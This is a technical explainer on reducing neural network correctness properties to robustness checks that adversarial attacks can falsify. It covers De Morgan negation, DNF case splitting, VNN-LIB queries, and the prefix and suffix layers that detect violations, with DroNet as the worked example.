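# Property reduction for neural network verification: turning a correctness property into a search for one violation

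## What is checked, and what counts as a violation

Neural network verification is the part of formal methods that tries to prove that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some region, not just on a finite set of test examples. Most verification tools accept only certain kinds of requirement. Property reduction gets around this limit by rewriting both the requirement and the network so that one of these tools can search for a violation. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) sets out a general version of the technique for deep neural networks (DNNs).

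### Networks and properties

A feed-forward network computes a function N from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ. Its n inputs pass through layers of units, without looping back, to produce m outputs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values it receives and adds a constant, the bias. Many units then apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the m outputs are scores for m classes, the network predicts the class with the largest score.

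ReLUs make verification difficult. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, treats each ReLU as having two phases, one flat and one sloping. If the phase of every unit is fixed, the network becomes linear, and a question about it in linear terms is an ordinary linear program. But there are up to 2ᵏ ways to fix the phases of k units.

A property has a pre-condition φ_X on the input and a post-condition φ_Y on the output, and its general form is

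for all x in ℝⁿ: φ_X(x) → φ_Y(N(x)).

The arrow means "if … then", so the property doesn't restrict the network's output on inputs that fail the pre-condition. A network and a property together form a correctness problem, and the goal is to prove or refute that the network satisfies the property. A violation, or counterexample, is an input x for which φ_X(x) is true and φ_Y(N(x)) is false, and one violation is enough to refute the property.

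Suppose the one-unit network N(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) must output at most 0.8 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The input (1, 1) gives 1, so the property is false. The violations are the points of the unit square where x₁ + x₂ > 1.8. They form a triangle in the top right corner with an area of 0.02, so a random test would land there about one time in fifty. For the ten-input network max(0, x₁ + … + x₁₀ − 9), with the same input and output bounds, the corresponding corner has a volume of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, even though (1, …, 1) is still an obvious violation.

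### Boxes and polytopes

The conditions φ_X and φ_Y could in principle be anything, but property reduction needs them expressed in terms of linear inequalities of the form a₁z₁ + … + a_d z_d ≤ b. In the plane, the points that satisfy such an inequality lie on one side of a straight line or on the line itself.

A box, also called a hyperrectangle, sets a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate separately. In the plane, it is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The unit hypercube [0,1]ⁿ is the box in which every coordinate runs from 0 to 1.

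A halfspace polytope is the set of points that satisfy all the linear inequalities in a list. The inequalities can be written together as Az ≤ b, where each row of the matrix A holds the coefficients of one inequality and the vector b holds the constants. For example, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) consists of the points with −z₁ ≤ 0, −z₂ ≤ 0 and z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, so the rows of A are (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1), and b is (0, 0, 1). Every box is a polytope with two rows per coordinate, but some polytopes, such as this triangle, are not boxes. The smallest box around the triangle is the unit square, half of which lies outside the triangle.

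The same difference appears when a property covers inputs "close to" a given image. If each pixel may change by at most ε, the permitted inputs form a box. If the changes summed over all pixels may total at most ε, the permitted region in two dimensions is a diamond, which is a polytope but not a box. Polytopes are always convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of their points stays inside. An L-shaped region is not convex, so describing it takes a union of polytopes.

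### Kinds of property

Robustness properties require a classifier to predict the same class throughout an input region. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021), which presents a tool that translates problems into the formats of 13 verifiers, gives an example using Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The property requires every image whose pixels are all within ε of those in one picture from the collection to receive the same class as that picture.

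Reachability properties constrain the output values themselves, so they make sense for networks that do not classify. For example, a network that sets the speed of an autonomous car should never output a speed above the car's physical maximum.

Differential properties compare two networks. For example, someone who stores a network's weights at lower precision to save memory may want a guarantee that the old and new versions agree on every input. Joining the two networks into one larger network puts this requirement in the general form above.

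Properties also differ in how much of the input space they cover. The clothing property is local because it covers only the neighbourhood of one picture, while the speed property is global because it covers every input in the network's domain. Taken literally, global robustness requires the same class for all inputs, which no useful clothing classifier could satisfy. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the new version of the field's standard language for writing verification problems, mentions global robustness as a case where the same network appears twice in one problem, so that its outputs at two different inputs can be compared.

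### The running example: DroNet

DroNet is a network for steering a small quadrotor through city streets. Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues (2018), in *DroNet*, trained it on images from a car and a bicycle. Its input is a single greyscale camera frame of 200 by 200 pixels, which makes 40,000 numbers, and its two outputs are a steering angle and a probability of collision. (Its designers concede that the second is not strictly a probability.) Shriver and colleagues wrote a safety property for it. If the probability of collision is at most 0.1, the steering angle must lie within 5 degrees of straight ahead:

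for all x in [0,1]⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰: N(x)_P ≤ 0.1 → −5° ≤ N(x)_S ≤ 5°.

The condition on the collision probability is to the left of the arrow, but it concerns an output, so it has to move into the post-condition to fit the general form. The pre-condition is then only that x is an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the post-condition is that the collision probability exceeds 0.1 or the steering is within ±5 degrees. With steering on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, the acceptable outputs form a T, where the bar is everything above 0.1 and the stem is the narrow column below it. The forbidden outputs are the two areas on either side of the stem.

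The rule makes physical sense because a sharp turn at high speed is risky. DroNet's controller aims for a speed of (1 − p) times the maximum, where p is the collision probability, so a value of 0.1 or less means at least nine tenths of full speed. Still, the steering output can reach 90 degrees either way, and the drone might well need to steer more than five degrees to follow a bend in an empty street. The controller also averages each steering command with the previous one, so a single bad frame does not turn the drone by the full amount. Because the property is global, an image of pure static that no camera would ever record counts as a violation if the outputs break the rule. A violation proves that the network breaks the stated rule, but the engineer must judge whether the rule is a good one.

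### Falsifiers, verifiers and the meaning of "sat"

A falsifier looks for violations but cannot prove that none exists. A verifier can prove that a property holds. A complete verifier decides every problem it supports, given enough time. An incomplete verifier may fail to reach an answer, typically because it uses loose bounds on the network's behaviour.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, in which SobolBox, SuperSimple and nnenum all took part. SobolBox is a falsifier that treats the network as a black box, spreads sample points over the permitted inputs and then optimises from the most promising ones. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier, runs an adversarial attack and then computes bounds on the outputs. If the bounds do not settle whether the property holds,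 it returns "unknown". nnenum is complete for ReLU networks, though like every entrant it had to work within a time limit.

These tools take a query, which is a set of constraints that describes a violation. They answer "sat" (satisfiable) if some input meets all the constraints and "unsat" if none does. A "sat" answer therefore means that the property is false and the tool has found an input that breaks it. An "unsat" answer means that the property holds, provided that the tool is sound. SobolBox also prints "unsat" when the outputs it has found lie outside the forbidden region, and its developer describes those answers as high-confidence but unsound.

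This convention confuses newcomers, and inconsistent notation adds to the confusion. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses Q for the outputs the solver searches for, so an output in Q is a failure. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Q is the desired condition, and the solver searches for an input with P(x) and not Q(f(x)). The same paper points out that VNN-LIB accepts only satisfaction queries, so specification writers have to negate the requirement by hand. One of the sample files that Roy and colleagues print contains the line "Y0 ≤ Y1", which describes the failure if output 0 is supposed to be larger.

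An outsider can check a "sat" much more easily than an "unsat", by running the network on the reported input. So when two tools in the contest disagreed, the organisers accepted the claim of a violation only if the tool that made it supplied a valid counterexample. A tool lost 150 points for a wrong answer and gained 10 for a right one.

### Why an attack cannot be aimed at DroNet directly

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a classifier label it differently. The attack usually keeps the changed input within a fixed distance of the original, so a successful attack finds a violation of a local robustness property.

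Attacks can handle a network of DroNet's size and structure, whereas the verifiers of 2021, according to Shriver and colleagues, either failed to run on it or could not finish in a reasonable time. But an attack needs a label that changes exactly when the rule is broken, and DroNet has no classes and so no such label. Treating the larger of its two outputs as the class would not work, because that comparison has nothing to do with the rule. DroNet's raw steering output runs from −1 to 1 and stands for −90 to 90 degrees, so 5 degrees is about 0.056. Suppose an attack raises steering from 0.02 to 0.05 and lowers the probability from 0.05 to 0.03. The class flips, but the drone turns by 4.5 degrees and the property still holds.

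### The idea of reduction

A similar mismatch arose in software verification decades ago. In 1991, Godefroid and Wolper's *Using Partial Orders for the Efficient Verification of Deadlock Freedom* presented a fast algorithm for finding deadlocks, states in which every process of a concurrent program is stuck. The algorithm was fast because it skipped most of the program's states. On a protocol with seven participants, it visited 35 states where the classical search visited 2,016. Because it skipped states, they could not use it directly to check whether a program ever reached a particular bad state, so they changed the program. For a safety property that depends on the history of a run, they described the forbidden runs with a small automaton and ran it alongside the program, which turned the property into a question about reaching an error state. They then gave every process an extra step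 that leads to a dead end. The processes can take this step only all together and only from the error state. The modified program has a deadlock at that dead end exactly when the original program can reach the error state.

Shriver and colleagues apply the same technique to networks. (Ehlers had already noted in 2017 that one can build a Boolean combination of linear conditions into the network itself, with an extra output to signal whether the combination is true.) Their reduction negates the property, splits the negation into cases, and for each case adds layers to the network that test for that violation. Each new network takes inputs from the unit hypercube and has two outputs, and the property to check is always that output 0 is larger than output 1. This is a robustness property in which the class must always be "no violation". The new problems are equivalid with the original, meaning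 that the original property holds exactly when all the new ones do. DroNet's rule becomes two such problems, one for steering too far left and one for steering too far right, and an attack that flips the class in either produces an image on which DroNet breaks the rule.

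## Negating the property and splitting it into cases

### From "for all" to "there exists"

A correctness property makes a claim about every input in a region, and no tool can run the network on all of them. The denial of the property is easier to work with because it concerns a single input. The property fails exactly when at least one violation exists, so its negation is

there exists x in ℝⁿ such that φ_X(x) and not φ_Y(N(x)).

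The pre-condition passes through the negation unchanged.

If φ_Y is a compound condition, the "not" has to move inwards, by De Morgan's laws, until only inequalities remain. "Not (A and B)" becomes "(not A) or (not B)", and "not (A or B)" becomes "(not A) and (not B)". Once the "not" applies to a single comparison, it can be removed by reversing the comparison, so "not (z ≤ b)" becomes "z > b". *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes a compiler that performs this step. In its example, the negation of "x ≥ 7 and y < 3" becomes "x < 7 or y ≥ 3". The step doesn't change the number of comparisons in the formula.

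When the compiler finds a "for all", it negates the body, treats the result as a "there exists", and records that the final answer must be reversed. This works only if the specification does not mix the two kinds of quantifier. For example, the negation of "for every image, there is a small change that alters the label" is "there is an image whose label stays the same under every small change". This still contains a claim about all changes, so the compiler rejects the specification with an error.

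### Disjunctive normal form

De Morgan's laws leave the negated property as a mix of ands and ors. Converting it to disjunctive normal form (DNF) moves the ors to the outside using the distributive law, which turns "A and (B or C)" into "(A and B) or (A and C)". Each disjunct is then a list of inequalities that must all hold. If the inequalities are linear, each disjunct describes a polytope in the combined space of inputs and outputs, and the negated property describes a union of polytopes.

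A verifier can search each disjunct separately because "there exists" distributes over "or". An input satisfies "D₁ or … or D_k" exactly when it satisfies at least one Dᵢ. A single "sat" therefore refutes the property, and the other searches can stop. Proving the property requires "unsat" from all k searches, so if k − 1 return "unsat" and the last one runs out of time, the property remains undecided.

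Splitting at an "and" would not work, because each part can have a solution even when no single value satisfies both. For example, some numbers are above 1 and some are below 0, but none are both. The reduction therefore needs an OR of ANDs, rather than the AND of ORs that solvers for Boolean logic usually take as input.

For DroNet, let S be the steering angle and P the collision probability. The negated rule is

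x in [0,1]⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ and P ≤ 0.1 and (S < −5° or S > 5°).

There is one "or", so the distributive law produces two disjuncts:

D₁: x in [0,1]⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ and P ≤ 0.1 and S < −5°

D₂: x in [0,1]⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ and P ≤ 0.1 and S > 5°

Each case has two output inequalities besides the 80,000 bounds on the pixels. If a verifier returns "unsat" for D₁ and finds a frame with P = 0.04 and S = 12° for D₂, the rule is false, but the engineer also knows that the network never breaks it by steering below −5°.

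The DroNet properties in Shriver and colleagues' experiments are slightly more general. They require the steering angle to stay within d degrees of zero whenever the collision probability is between p_min and p_max. The lower limit on the probability adds a third output inequality to each disjunct, but there are still two disjuncts.

### Counting the cases

A proof requires one search for each disjunct, and the number of inequalities in a disjunct determines how much that search has to check. The number of disjuncts and the number of inequalities in each can vary independently.

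Robustness for a classifier with m classes requires the score of the correct class c to exceed every other score, which is an "and" of m − 1 comparisons. Its negation is an "or" that holds when some other class scores at least as high as c. This gives m − 1 disjuncts with one output inequality each, or nine searches for a classifier with ten classes. The rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describe the encoding as a disjunction in which the network predicts any of the other classes. With ten classes, encoding "predicts class j" literally would take nine inequalities per disjunct, or 81 in total, because j must beat all of its rivals. But the disjuncts together cover the same outputs, apart from ties, if each one only compares j with c, so nine inequalities are enough.

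Negating a property can also produce a single case, as in ACAS Xu, a widely used set of test problems. It consists of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with five inputs and five output scores. Its second property requires that one particular score is never the largest. This is an "or" (at least one of the other four scores is at least as high), so the negation is an "and" (the score exceeds all four others), which gives one disjunct with four output inequalities.

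More generally, suppose that k of the m classes are acceptable in some region. A violation occurs when some unacceptable class outscores every acceptable one, which gives m − k disjuncts of k inequalities each. Robustness is the case k = 1, and the ACAS Xu property is the case m = 5, k = 4. Accepting more classes leaves fewer ways to violate the property, and each way requires more inequalities to hold at once.

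In an example from the DNNV paper by Shriver and colleagues, if the network classifies a Fashion-MNIST picture as a coat, the score for "pullover" must not be lower than the score for "sneaker". In a violation, "coat" scores higher than the nine other classes and "pullover" scores lower than "sneaker". These conditions form a single disjunct with ten output inequalities. One of them is redundant, because "coat" must score higher than "pullover" if it scores higher than "sneaker" and "sneaker" scores higher than "pullover".

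If two networks N and N′ must agree to within a tolerance ε on each of m outputs, the property is violated when any one output differs by more than ε in either direction. The negated property therefore has 2m disjuncts, each a single inequality of the form Nᵢ(x) − N′ᵢ(x) > ε or N′ᵢ(x) − Nᵢ(x) > ε.

| Property | Disjuncts | Output inequalities in each |
|---|---|---|
| DroNet steering rule | 2 | 2 |
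| Robustness with m classes | m − 1 | 1 |
| ACAS Xu: one of five scores is never the largest | 1 | 4 |
| Fashion-MNIST: "coat" implies pullover not below sneaker | 1 | 10 |
| Two networks agree within ε on m outputs | 2m | 1 |

Checking that two networks predict the same class takes more computation. A violation is a pair of different classes, one for each network, so there are m(m − 1) disjuncts, and each needs m − 1 inequalities per network to express the two predictions. With ten classes, that makes 90 disjuncts of 18 inequalities each. Shriver and colleagues' test problems for two ten-class image classifiers include one global equivalence property and 90 "targeted" versions of it, presumably one for each pair.

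The pre-condition can also multiply the number of disjuncts. The 2025 competition allowed disjunctions there too, for example so that one specification could cover several boxes of inputs. Robustness over three boxes and ten classes has 3 × 9 = 27 disjuncts.

These counts depend partly on the rewriting, since a formula can have several DNFs. Shriver and colleagues also tested classifiers of handwritten digits on properties that require the scores for classes a and b to be closer to each other than either is to the score for class c. Write p for a's score minus c's, and q for b's score minus c's. The property is then |p − q| < |p| and |p − q| < |q|. Its negation is an "or" of two comparisons between absolute values, and each comparison splits into two pairs of linear inequalities, so a mechanical expansion produces four disjuncts. The four regions overlap, however, and two disjuncts are enough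 to cover the same violations: "q ≥ 2p and 2q ≥ p", or "q ≤ 2p and 2q ≤ p".

### When the cases multiply

The distributive law copies parts of the formula, and the copying can get out of hand. Suppose the negated property is

(A₁ or B₁) and (A₂ or B₂) and … and (Aₙ or Bₙ),

where each letter is one inequality. A disjunct must take either A or B from every bracket, so there are 2ⁿ of them. With n = 10, the original 20 inequalities expand to 1,024 disjuncts. With n = 20, 40 inequalities expand to 1,048,576 disjuncts. At one second per search, a proof would then take about twelve days.

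An ordinary-looking requirement can produce exponentially many disjuncts. Requiring every one of the n outputs to stay within its range gives only 2n disjuncts, because a single output that is too low or too high is a violation. Requiring at least one output to stay within its range gives 2ⁿ, because a violation needs every output to be too low or too high. With two outputs, the acceptable points form a cross and the violations fill the four corners around it. No convex disjunct can contain points from two corners without also containing part of the cross, so at least four disjuncts are needed. The same argument applies to the 2ⁿ corners in n dimensions, so no DNF can use fewer than 2ⁿ disjuncts.

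In other cases, nearly all the disjuncts are empty. Suppose a single output y must lie in one of n bands: from 1 to 2, from 3 to 4, and so on. The negation is "(y < 1 or y > 2) and (y < 3 or y > 4) and …", which again expands to 2ⁿ disjuncts. But a number outside all the bands is either below the first, above the last or in one of the gaps, so only n + 1 disjuncts contain any points, or 21 out of more than a million when n = 20.

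One way to avoid writing out the list is to keep the brackets and add a variable to each. Suppose Aᵢ is the inequality aᵢ ≤ 0 and Bᵢ is bᵢ ≤ 0. Let tᵢ be a switch that can only be 0 or 1, and let M be a number at least as large as any value that aᵢ or bᵢ can reach. The bracket "Aᵢ or Bᵢ" then becomes the pair

aᵢ ≤ M·tᵢ and bᵢ ≤ M·(1 − tᵢ).

When tᵢ is 0, Aᵢ must hold and the other inequality has no effect. When tᵢ is 1, the reverse is true. For n = 20 this takes 40 inequalities and 20 switches. The Tseitin encoding in Boolean logic uses a similar idea. It gives each part of a formula a variable, which other parts can use instead of copying that part. The new formula has a solution exactly when the old one does.

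The alternative is to leave the splitting to the solver. It picks A₁ from the first bracket, checks whether the network could still satisfy everything chosen so far, moves on to the next bracket, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. If A₁ and B₂ are incompatible, the solver can discard every disjunct that contains both, which removes 262,144 disjuncts when n = 20. In the example where at least one output must stay within its range, suppose the solver can show that output 1 never leaves its range. Then both A₁ and B₁ are impossible, and the proof is complete after two checks. A tool that received the expanded list would need about a million queries to reach the same conclusion. NeuralSAT, one of the verifiers in the report by Kaulen and colleagues, uses a framework of this kind called DPLL(T), in which the solver also records each contradiction as a new constraint to avoid repeating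 it.

Neither method removes the cases, so in the worst case the solver still has to go through exponentially many combinations of choices. Daggitt and colleagues leave this growth out of their analysis of compilation time, arguing that solving an exponential number of queries takes far longer than generating them. Specifications in common use produce a modest number of queries. For example, their compiler turns all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in about half a second.

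### VNN-LIB: a language for violations

VNN-LIB, the common language for these queries, borrows its notation from SMT-LIB, the standard language for general-purpose logic solvers. It refers to a network stored separately in ONNX, a widely used format for trained models. According to the competition rules, a VNN-LIB file describes the violation, not the property.

It is easy to encode the safe outputs by mistake instead of the unsafe ones. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti et al., 2023) presents the first version of the VNN-LIB language with an example from adaptive cruise control. The network receives the car's speed, the relative speed of another car and the distance between them, and it suggests an acceleration y₀. The paper's formula lists the permitted inputs and then the safe outputs, −3 ≤ y₀ ≤ 1. If a competition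 tool ran on a file containing those lines, "sat" would mean only that the network behaves acceptably on at least one input. The competition file needs the opposite output condition, "y₀ < −3 or y₀ > 1".

Version 1.0 was confusing in other ways. A file consisted only of assertions, and by convention names beginning with X stood for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs. According to Roy and colleagues, the lack of a formal syntax led solvers to implement incompatible variants. The language also had no formal semantics and no way to specify whether numbers were floating-point or real. The numbering of pixels was unclear too. For inputs with several dimensions, Demarchi and colleagues allow a notation that gives each element a single number. They call the order row-major, meaning that the last index changes fastest, but their formula makes the first index change fastest. On a 200 by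 200 camera frame, a tool that followed the description would number the second pixel of the top row 1, while a tool that followed the formula would number it 200.

Daggitt (2025) announced the new version that December in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, and the paper by Roy and colleagues followed in May 2026. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar, a type system and a formal semantics, which the team also encoded in the proof assistant Agda to check that the definitions fit together. Each file now declares the network's inputs and outputs with their types and shapes. A query is the question of whether, given the network files, some assignment of input values makes all the assertions true.

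If the model file has one input and two separate outputs, the DroNet query could look like this after the line with the version number.

```
(declare-network dronet
  (declare-input  image real [200,200])
  (declare-output steer real [1])
  (declare-output coll  real [1]))

; permitted inputs: every pixel lies between 0 and 1
(assert (and (>= image[0,0] 0.0) (<= image[0,0] 1.0)))
; ... and likewise for the other 39,999 pixels

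; forbidden outputs
(assert (<= coll[0] 0.1))
(assert (or (< (* 90.0 steer[0]) -5.0)
            (> (* 90.0 steer[0])  5.0)))
```

The operators come before their arguments, so "(<= coll[0] 0.1)" means the collision probability is at most 0.1. The factor of 90 converts DroNet's raw steering output into degrees. The type "real" explicitly allows the solver to treat the network as an exact function on real numbers, although the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. A writer who does not want to allow this declares a type such as float32 instead.

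The assertions contain no quantifiers, and the definition of a query supplies only "there exists", so a file cannot express "for all images". The grammar also has no "not" or "if … then", only "and", "or" and six comparisons. The negation of each comparison is also among the six, so De Morgan's laws can always bring a negated property into this form. The comparison "!=" implicitly splits into two cases, because y ≠ 0 means y < 0 or y > 0.

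Another restriction is that a query can contain only the network's own variables. In SMT-LIB one could declare the switches tᵢ as additional unknowns, but VNN-LIB does not allow this. One must also convert any condition written in an input's natural units. In the Fashion-MNIST example from the DNNV paper, the network receives a pixel's brightness p as the normalised value x = (p − 0.2860)/0.3530, so the condition 0 ≤ p ≤ 1 becomes roughly −0.81 ≤ x ≤ 2.02. The compiler of Daggitt and colleagues solves such equations automatically and eliminates the variables that VNN-LIB does not allow.

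The grammar of version 2.0 lets "and" and "or" nest freely, so a file can hold the n two-way brackets without expanding them. Not every tool supports this. The 2025 competition used specifications already written as an OR of ANDs, and the documentation page *Verifying a specification* for Vehicle, the framework that contains Daggitt and colleagues' compiler, says that verifiers often do not support disjunction. For a tool that doesn't, the DroNet query becomes two files. Of the two steering lines, one file keeps the line for steering below −5 degrees and the other keeps the line for steering above 5, so each file contains only inequalities that must all hold.

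## Building a network that detects a violation

An attack looks for an input that changes a classifier's label, so Shriver and colleagues turn each disjunct's list of inequalities into layers. They attach a suffix of two small layers after the original network to test the inequalities. They also attach a prefix, a single layer that maps the unit hypercube onto a box of inputs, before the original network, which is unchanged. The combined network is a classifier that predicts class 1 for a violation of that disjunct and class 0 for everything else.

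### From inequalities to a matrix

Let y = N(x) be the network's output. The algorithm combines the m outputs and n inputs into one vector, z = (y, x), so one inequality can involve both. It swaps the two sides of any "≥" or ">", then moves the variables to the left and the constants to the right. It replaces a strict "<" with "≤" and lowers the constant to the next number the computer can represent. The whole disjunct is then Az ≤ b, with one row of A for each inequality.

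Take the network N(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and suppose that its output must stay below 0.9 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 5 and their sum is at most 1. The negated property has one disjunct with six inequalities:

```
  y   x1   x2  |    b
 -1    0    0  |  -0.9    output at least 0.9
  0    1    1  |   1      inputs sum to at most 1
  0    1    0  |   5      x1 at most 5
  0   -1    0  |   0      x1 at least 0
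  0    0    1  |   5      x2 at most 5
  0    0   -1  |   0      x2 at least 0
```

A row can also combine inputs with outputs, although none of these rows does. For example, if the output y had to stay below the input x₁, the violation y ≥ x₁ would give the row (−1, 1, 0) with a constant of 0.

For DroNet, the disjunct for steering too far left has 80,002 rows and 40,002 columns.

### The suffix

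The suffix has a hidden layer with one ReLU for each row of A. The weights of unit j are row j of the matrix, and its bias is −bⱼ. The layer therefore computes ReLU(Az − b), and each unit gives the amount by which z exceeds one inequality, or zero if the inequality holds. Two output units follow. Output 0 adds up the hidden units, and output 1 has only zero weights and a zero bias, so it is always 0. Output 0 is the suffix score,

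s(x) = max(0, a₁·z − b₁) + … + max(0, a_k·z − b_k), where z = (N(x), x),

and aⱼ is row j of A. The constant output exists only because a classifier needs a second class to compare with the first.

The network predicts class 1 when s(x) ≤ 0. A sum of ReLUs is never negative, so this happens only when s(x) is exactly 0 and the two outputs tie. The software must therefore count a tie as class 1. Many libraries pick the first of several equal outputs, which would label every violation "no violation". One of the falsifiers in the experiments, TensorFuzz, tests networks on randomly generated inputs. Shriver and colleagues gave it the explicit test "output 0 ≤ output 1".

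In DroNet's left-steering disjunct, the two output conditions are P ≤ 0.1 and S ≤ −5°, if one ignores the tiny adjustment for the strict inequality. The steering unit has weight 1 on S, weight 0 on P and bias 5. The probability unit has weight 0 on S, weight 1 on P and bias −0.1. Four camera frames could give these values:

| Steering S | Probability P | max(0, S + 5) | max(0, P − 0.1) | Score s |
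|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7° | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −3° | 0.05 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −7° | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 12° | 0.04 | 17 | 0 | 17 |

The frame with −7° and 0.05 is a violation. At −3°, the drone steers 2 degrees too little to break the rule, and at a probability of 0.3 the rule does not apply. The frame with 12° breaks the rule by steering right, so this suffix does not detect it. The suffix for the right-steering disjunct has weight −1 on S instead of 1, with the same bias of 5. Its steering unit gives max(0, −12 + 5) = 0, so the total score is 0 and that suffix detects the violation.

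The ReLUs are necessary because, without them, an inequality that holds by a wide margin could offset one that fails. The frame with −7° and 0.3, for example, would score −2 + 0.2 = −1.8, and the network would report a violation that doesn't exist.

The units of measurement affect the score, but not where it is zero. DNNF, the tool that implements the reduction, comes with a sample DroNet property in which Shriver and colleagues bound the log-odds of a collision, ln(P/(1 − P)), instead of P itself. The bound is −2.197, a probability of 0.1. They also bound the steering by ±0.0873, which is 5 degrees in radians. With these units, the frame with −3° and 0.05 scores about 0.035 and the frame with −7° and 0.3 scores about 1.35. The first score was ten times the second in degrees and probabilities, but is now almost forty times smaller. Both frames still count as non-violations, so a proof is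 unaffected, but the change of units does affect an attack that follows the gradient of s.

The steering bound in that sample, 0.0873, is about 7.9 degrees on DroNet's raw scale, where 1 stands for 90 degrees. If the model file keeps that scale, the tool checks a looser rule than the paper's 5-degree rule. Any violation it finds also breaks the paper's rule, but a proof would not rule out steering angles between 5 and 7.9 degrees.

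The suffix is tiny compared with the network. For one DroNet disjunct, it adds two hidden units and two outputs to a network of more than 475,000 neurons. *From Counterexamples to Confidence* (Afzal, 2026) also appends ReLU layers that encode a list of linear inequalities, and uses them to check robustness properties that account for the classifier's confidence.

### The prefix

The prefix translates between the unit hypercube and the original input region, so a falsifier needs to support only the hypercube. Suppose that input i may range from lbᵢ to ubᵢ, and let u be a point of the hypercube. The prefix computes

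xᵢ = lbᵢ + (ubᵢ − lbᵢ)·uᵢ

for every coordinate. In matrix form, this is a layer with the widths ub − lb on the diagonal of its weight matrix, zeros elsewhere, bias lb and no ReLU. For the small network above, both widths are 5 and both biases are 0, so u = (0.6, 0.2) becomes x = (3, 1).

For the normalised Fashion-MNIST pixels, which run from about −0.81 to 2.02, the width is 2.83 and the bias is −0.81. The prefix then does the same thing as the normalisation step, and u is the pixel's original brightness. For a robustness property that lets each input differ by at most ε from a picture c, the width is 2ε and the bias is cᵢ − ε, provided that cᵢ ± ε stays within the pixel range. The picture then corresponds to the centre of the hypercube, where every coordinate is 0.5. DroNet's pixels already run from 0 to 1, so its prefix has widths of 1 and biases of 0 and changes nothing. The prefix's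 full weight matrix would have 1.6 billion entries, so it makes sense to store only the diagonal.

Every point the prefix outputs lies within the bounds on the individual inputs, so the suffix doesn't need to test those bounds. Shriver and colleagues remove them before building the suffix, which cuts the DroNet disjunct from 80,002 rows to two and the small example from six to two. Their printed pseudocode omits this step and passes the full list of inequalities to both constructions. If the bounds are consistent, the extra rows always contribute zero to the score, but they would add 80,000 unnecessary ReLUs to DroNet.

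### Why the inputs bypass the network

The suffix sits at the end of the network, where the original inputs are normally no longer available. In the small example, the inputs (0.95, 0.02) and (1.95, 1.02) both produce the output 0.93, so no suffix could distinguish them from the output alone. Yet the first pair is a violation because it adds up to 0.97, while the property does not apply to the second pair, which adds up to 2.97.

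The algorithm therefore copies the inputs past the network and joins them to its outputs, which gives the suffix the full vector z = (N(x), x). If P is the prefix and S the suffix, the complete network is

N″(u) = S(N(P(u)), P(u)).

After the removal of the simple bounds, the small example's suffix score is

s = max(0, 0.9 − y) + max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

At u = (0.19, 0.004), the prefix outputs x = (0.95, 0.02), the network outputs 0.93, and the score is 0. At u = (0.6, 0.2), the prefix outputs x = (3, 1) and the network outputs 2. This output is above 0.9, but the sum of the inputs exceeds its limit by 3, so the score is 3.

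If none of the remaining rows involves an input, as with DroNet, the weights on the copied inputs are all zero and the bypass is unnecessary. Omitting it can matter because a bypass creates a second computation path, and Shriver and colleagues report that four of the verifiers in their experiments (Reluplex, Planet, ERAN and Neurify) did not support networks with multiple paths.

When a property relates two networks joined into one, a suffix row can compare their outputs. For example, the violation N₁(x) − N₂(x) ≥ ε gives a row with weights −1 and 1 on the two outputs and a bias of ε. If each network has its own copy of the input, the disjunct must also require the copies to be equal, which takes two inequalities per coordinate and makes the bypass necessary. Feeding one shared input to both networks avoids this.

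### Testing the algorithm for the box

Shriver and colleagues describe the prefix's box as the smallest one that contains all the inputs the disjunct permits, but their printed algorithm doesn't always find that box. It starts with bounds of −∞ and ∞ for every input xᵢ. Then, taking each inequality that involves only inputs separately, it computes the smallest and largest values xᵢ could have if that inequality held, and updates the current bounds when the new ones are tighter.

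In the small example, the bounds 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 5 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 5 give the box [0,5]². Taken alone, the inequality x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 limits neither input, because either one can be arbitrarily large if the other is negative enough. But neither input can be negative, so both are at most 1, and the smallest box is [0,1]².

The reduction is still correct with the larger box because the suffix contains the row for x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. If the suffix omitted that row along with the simple bounds, the input (3, 1) would score 0, and the tool would report a violation at a point where the property doesn't apply.

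A loose box makes the search harder. The violations form a triangle with corners (0.9, 0), (1, 0) and (0.95, 0.05), whose area is 0.0025. About one in 400 random points in [0,1]² lands in the triangle, compared with about one in 10,000 in [0,5]².

Finding the smallest box requires considering all the input inequalities together. One way is to solve two linear programs for each input, one to minimise it and one to maximise it, subject to all the inequalities. Inserting known bounds into each inequality separately takes less computation. Here, x₁ ≤ 1 − x₂ and x₂ ≥ 0 give x₁ ≤ 1. However, this method can miss the smallest box. For example, if the inequalities are x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1, adding them shows that x₁ ≤ 0.5, but inserting bounds into either one alone only gives x₁ ≤ 1.

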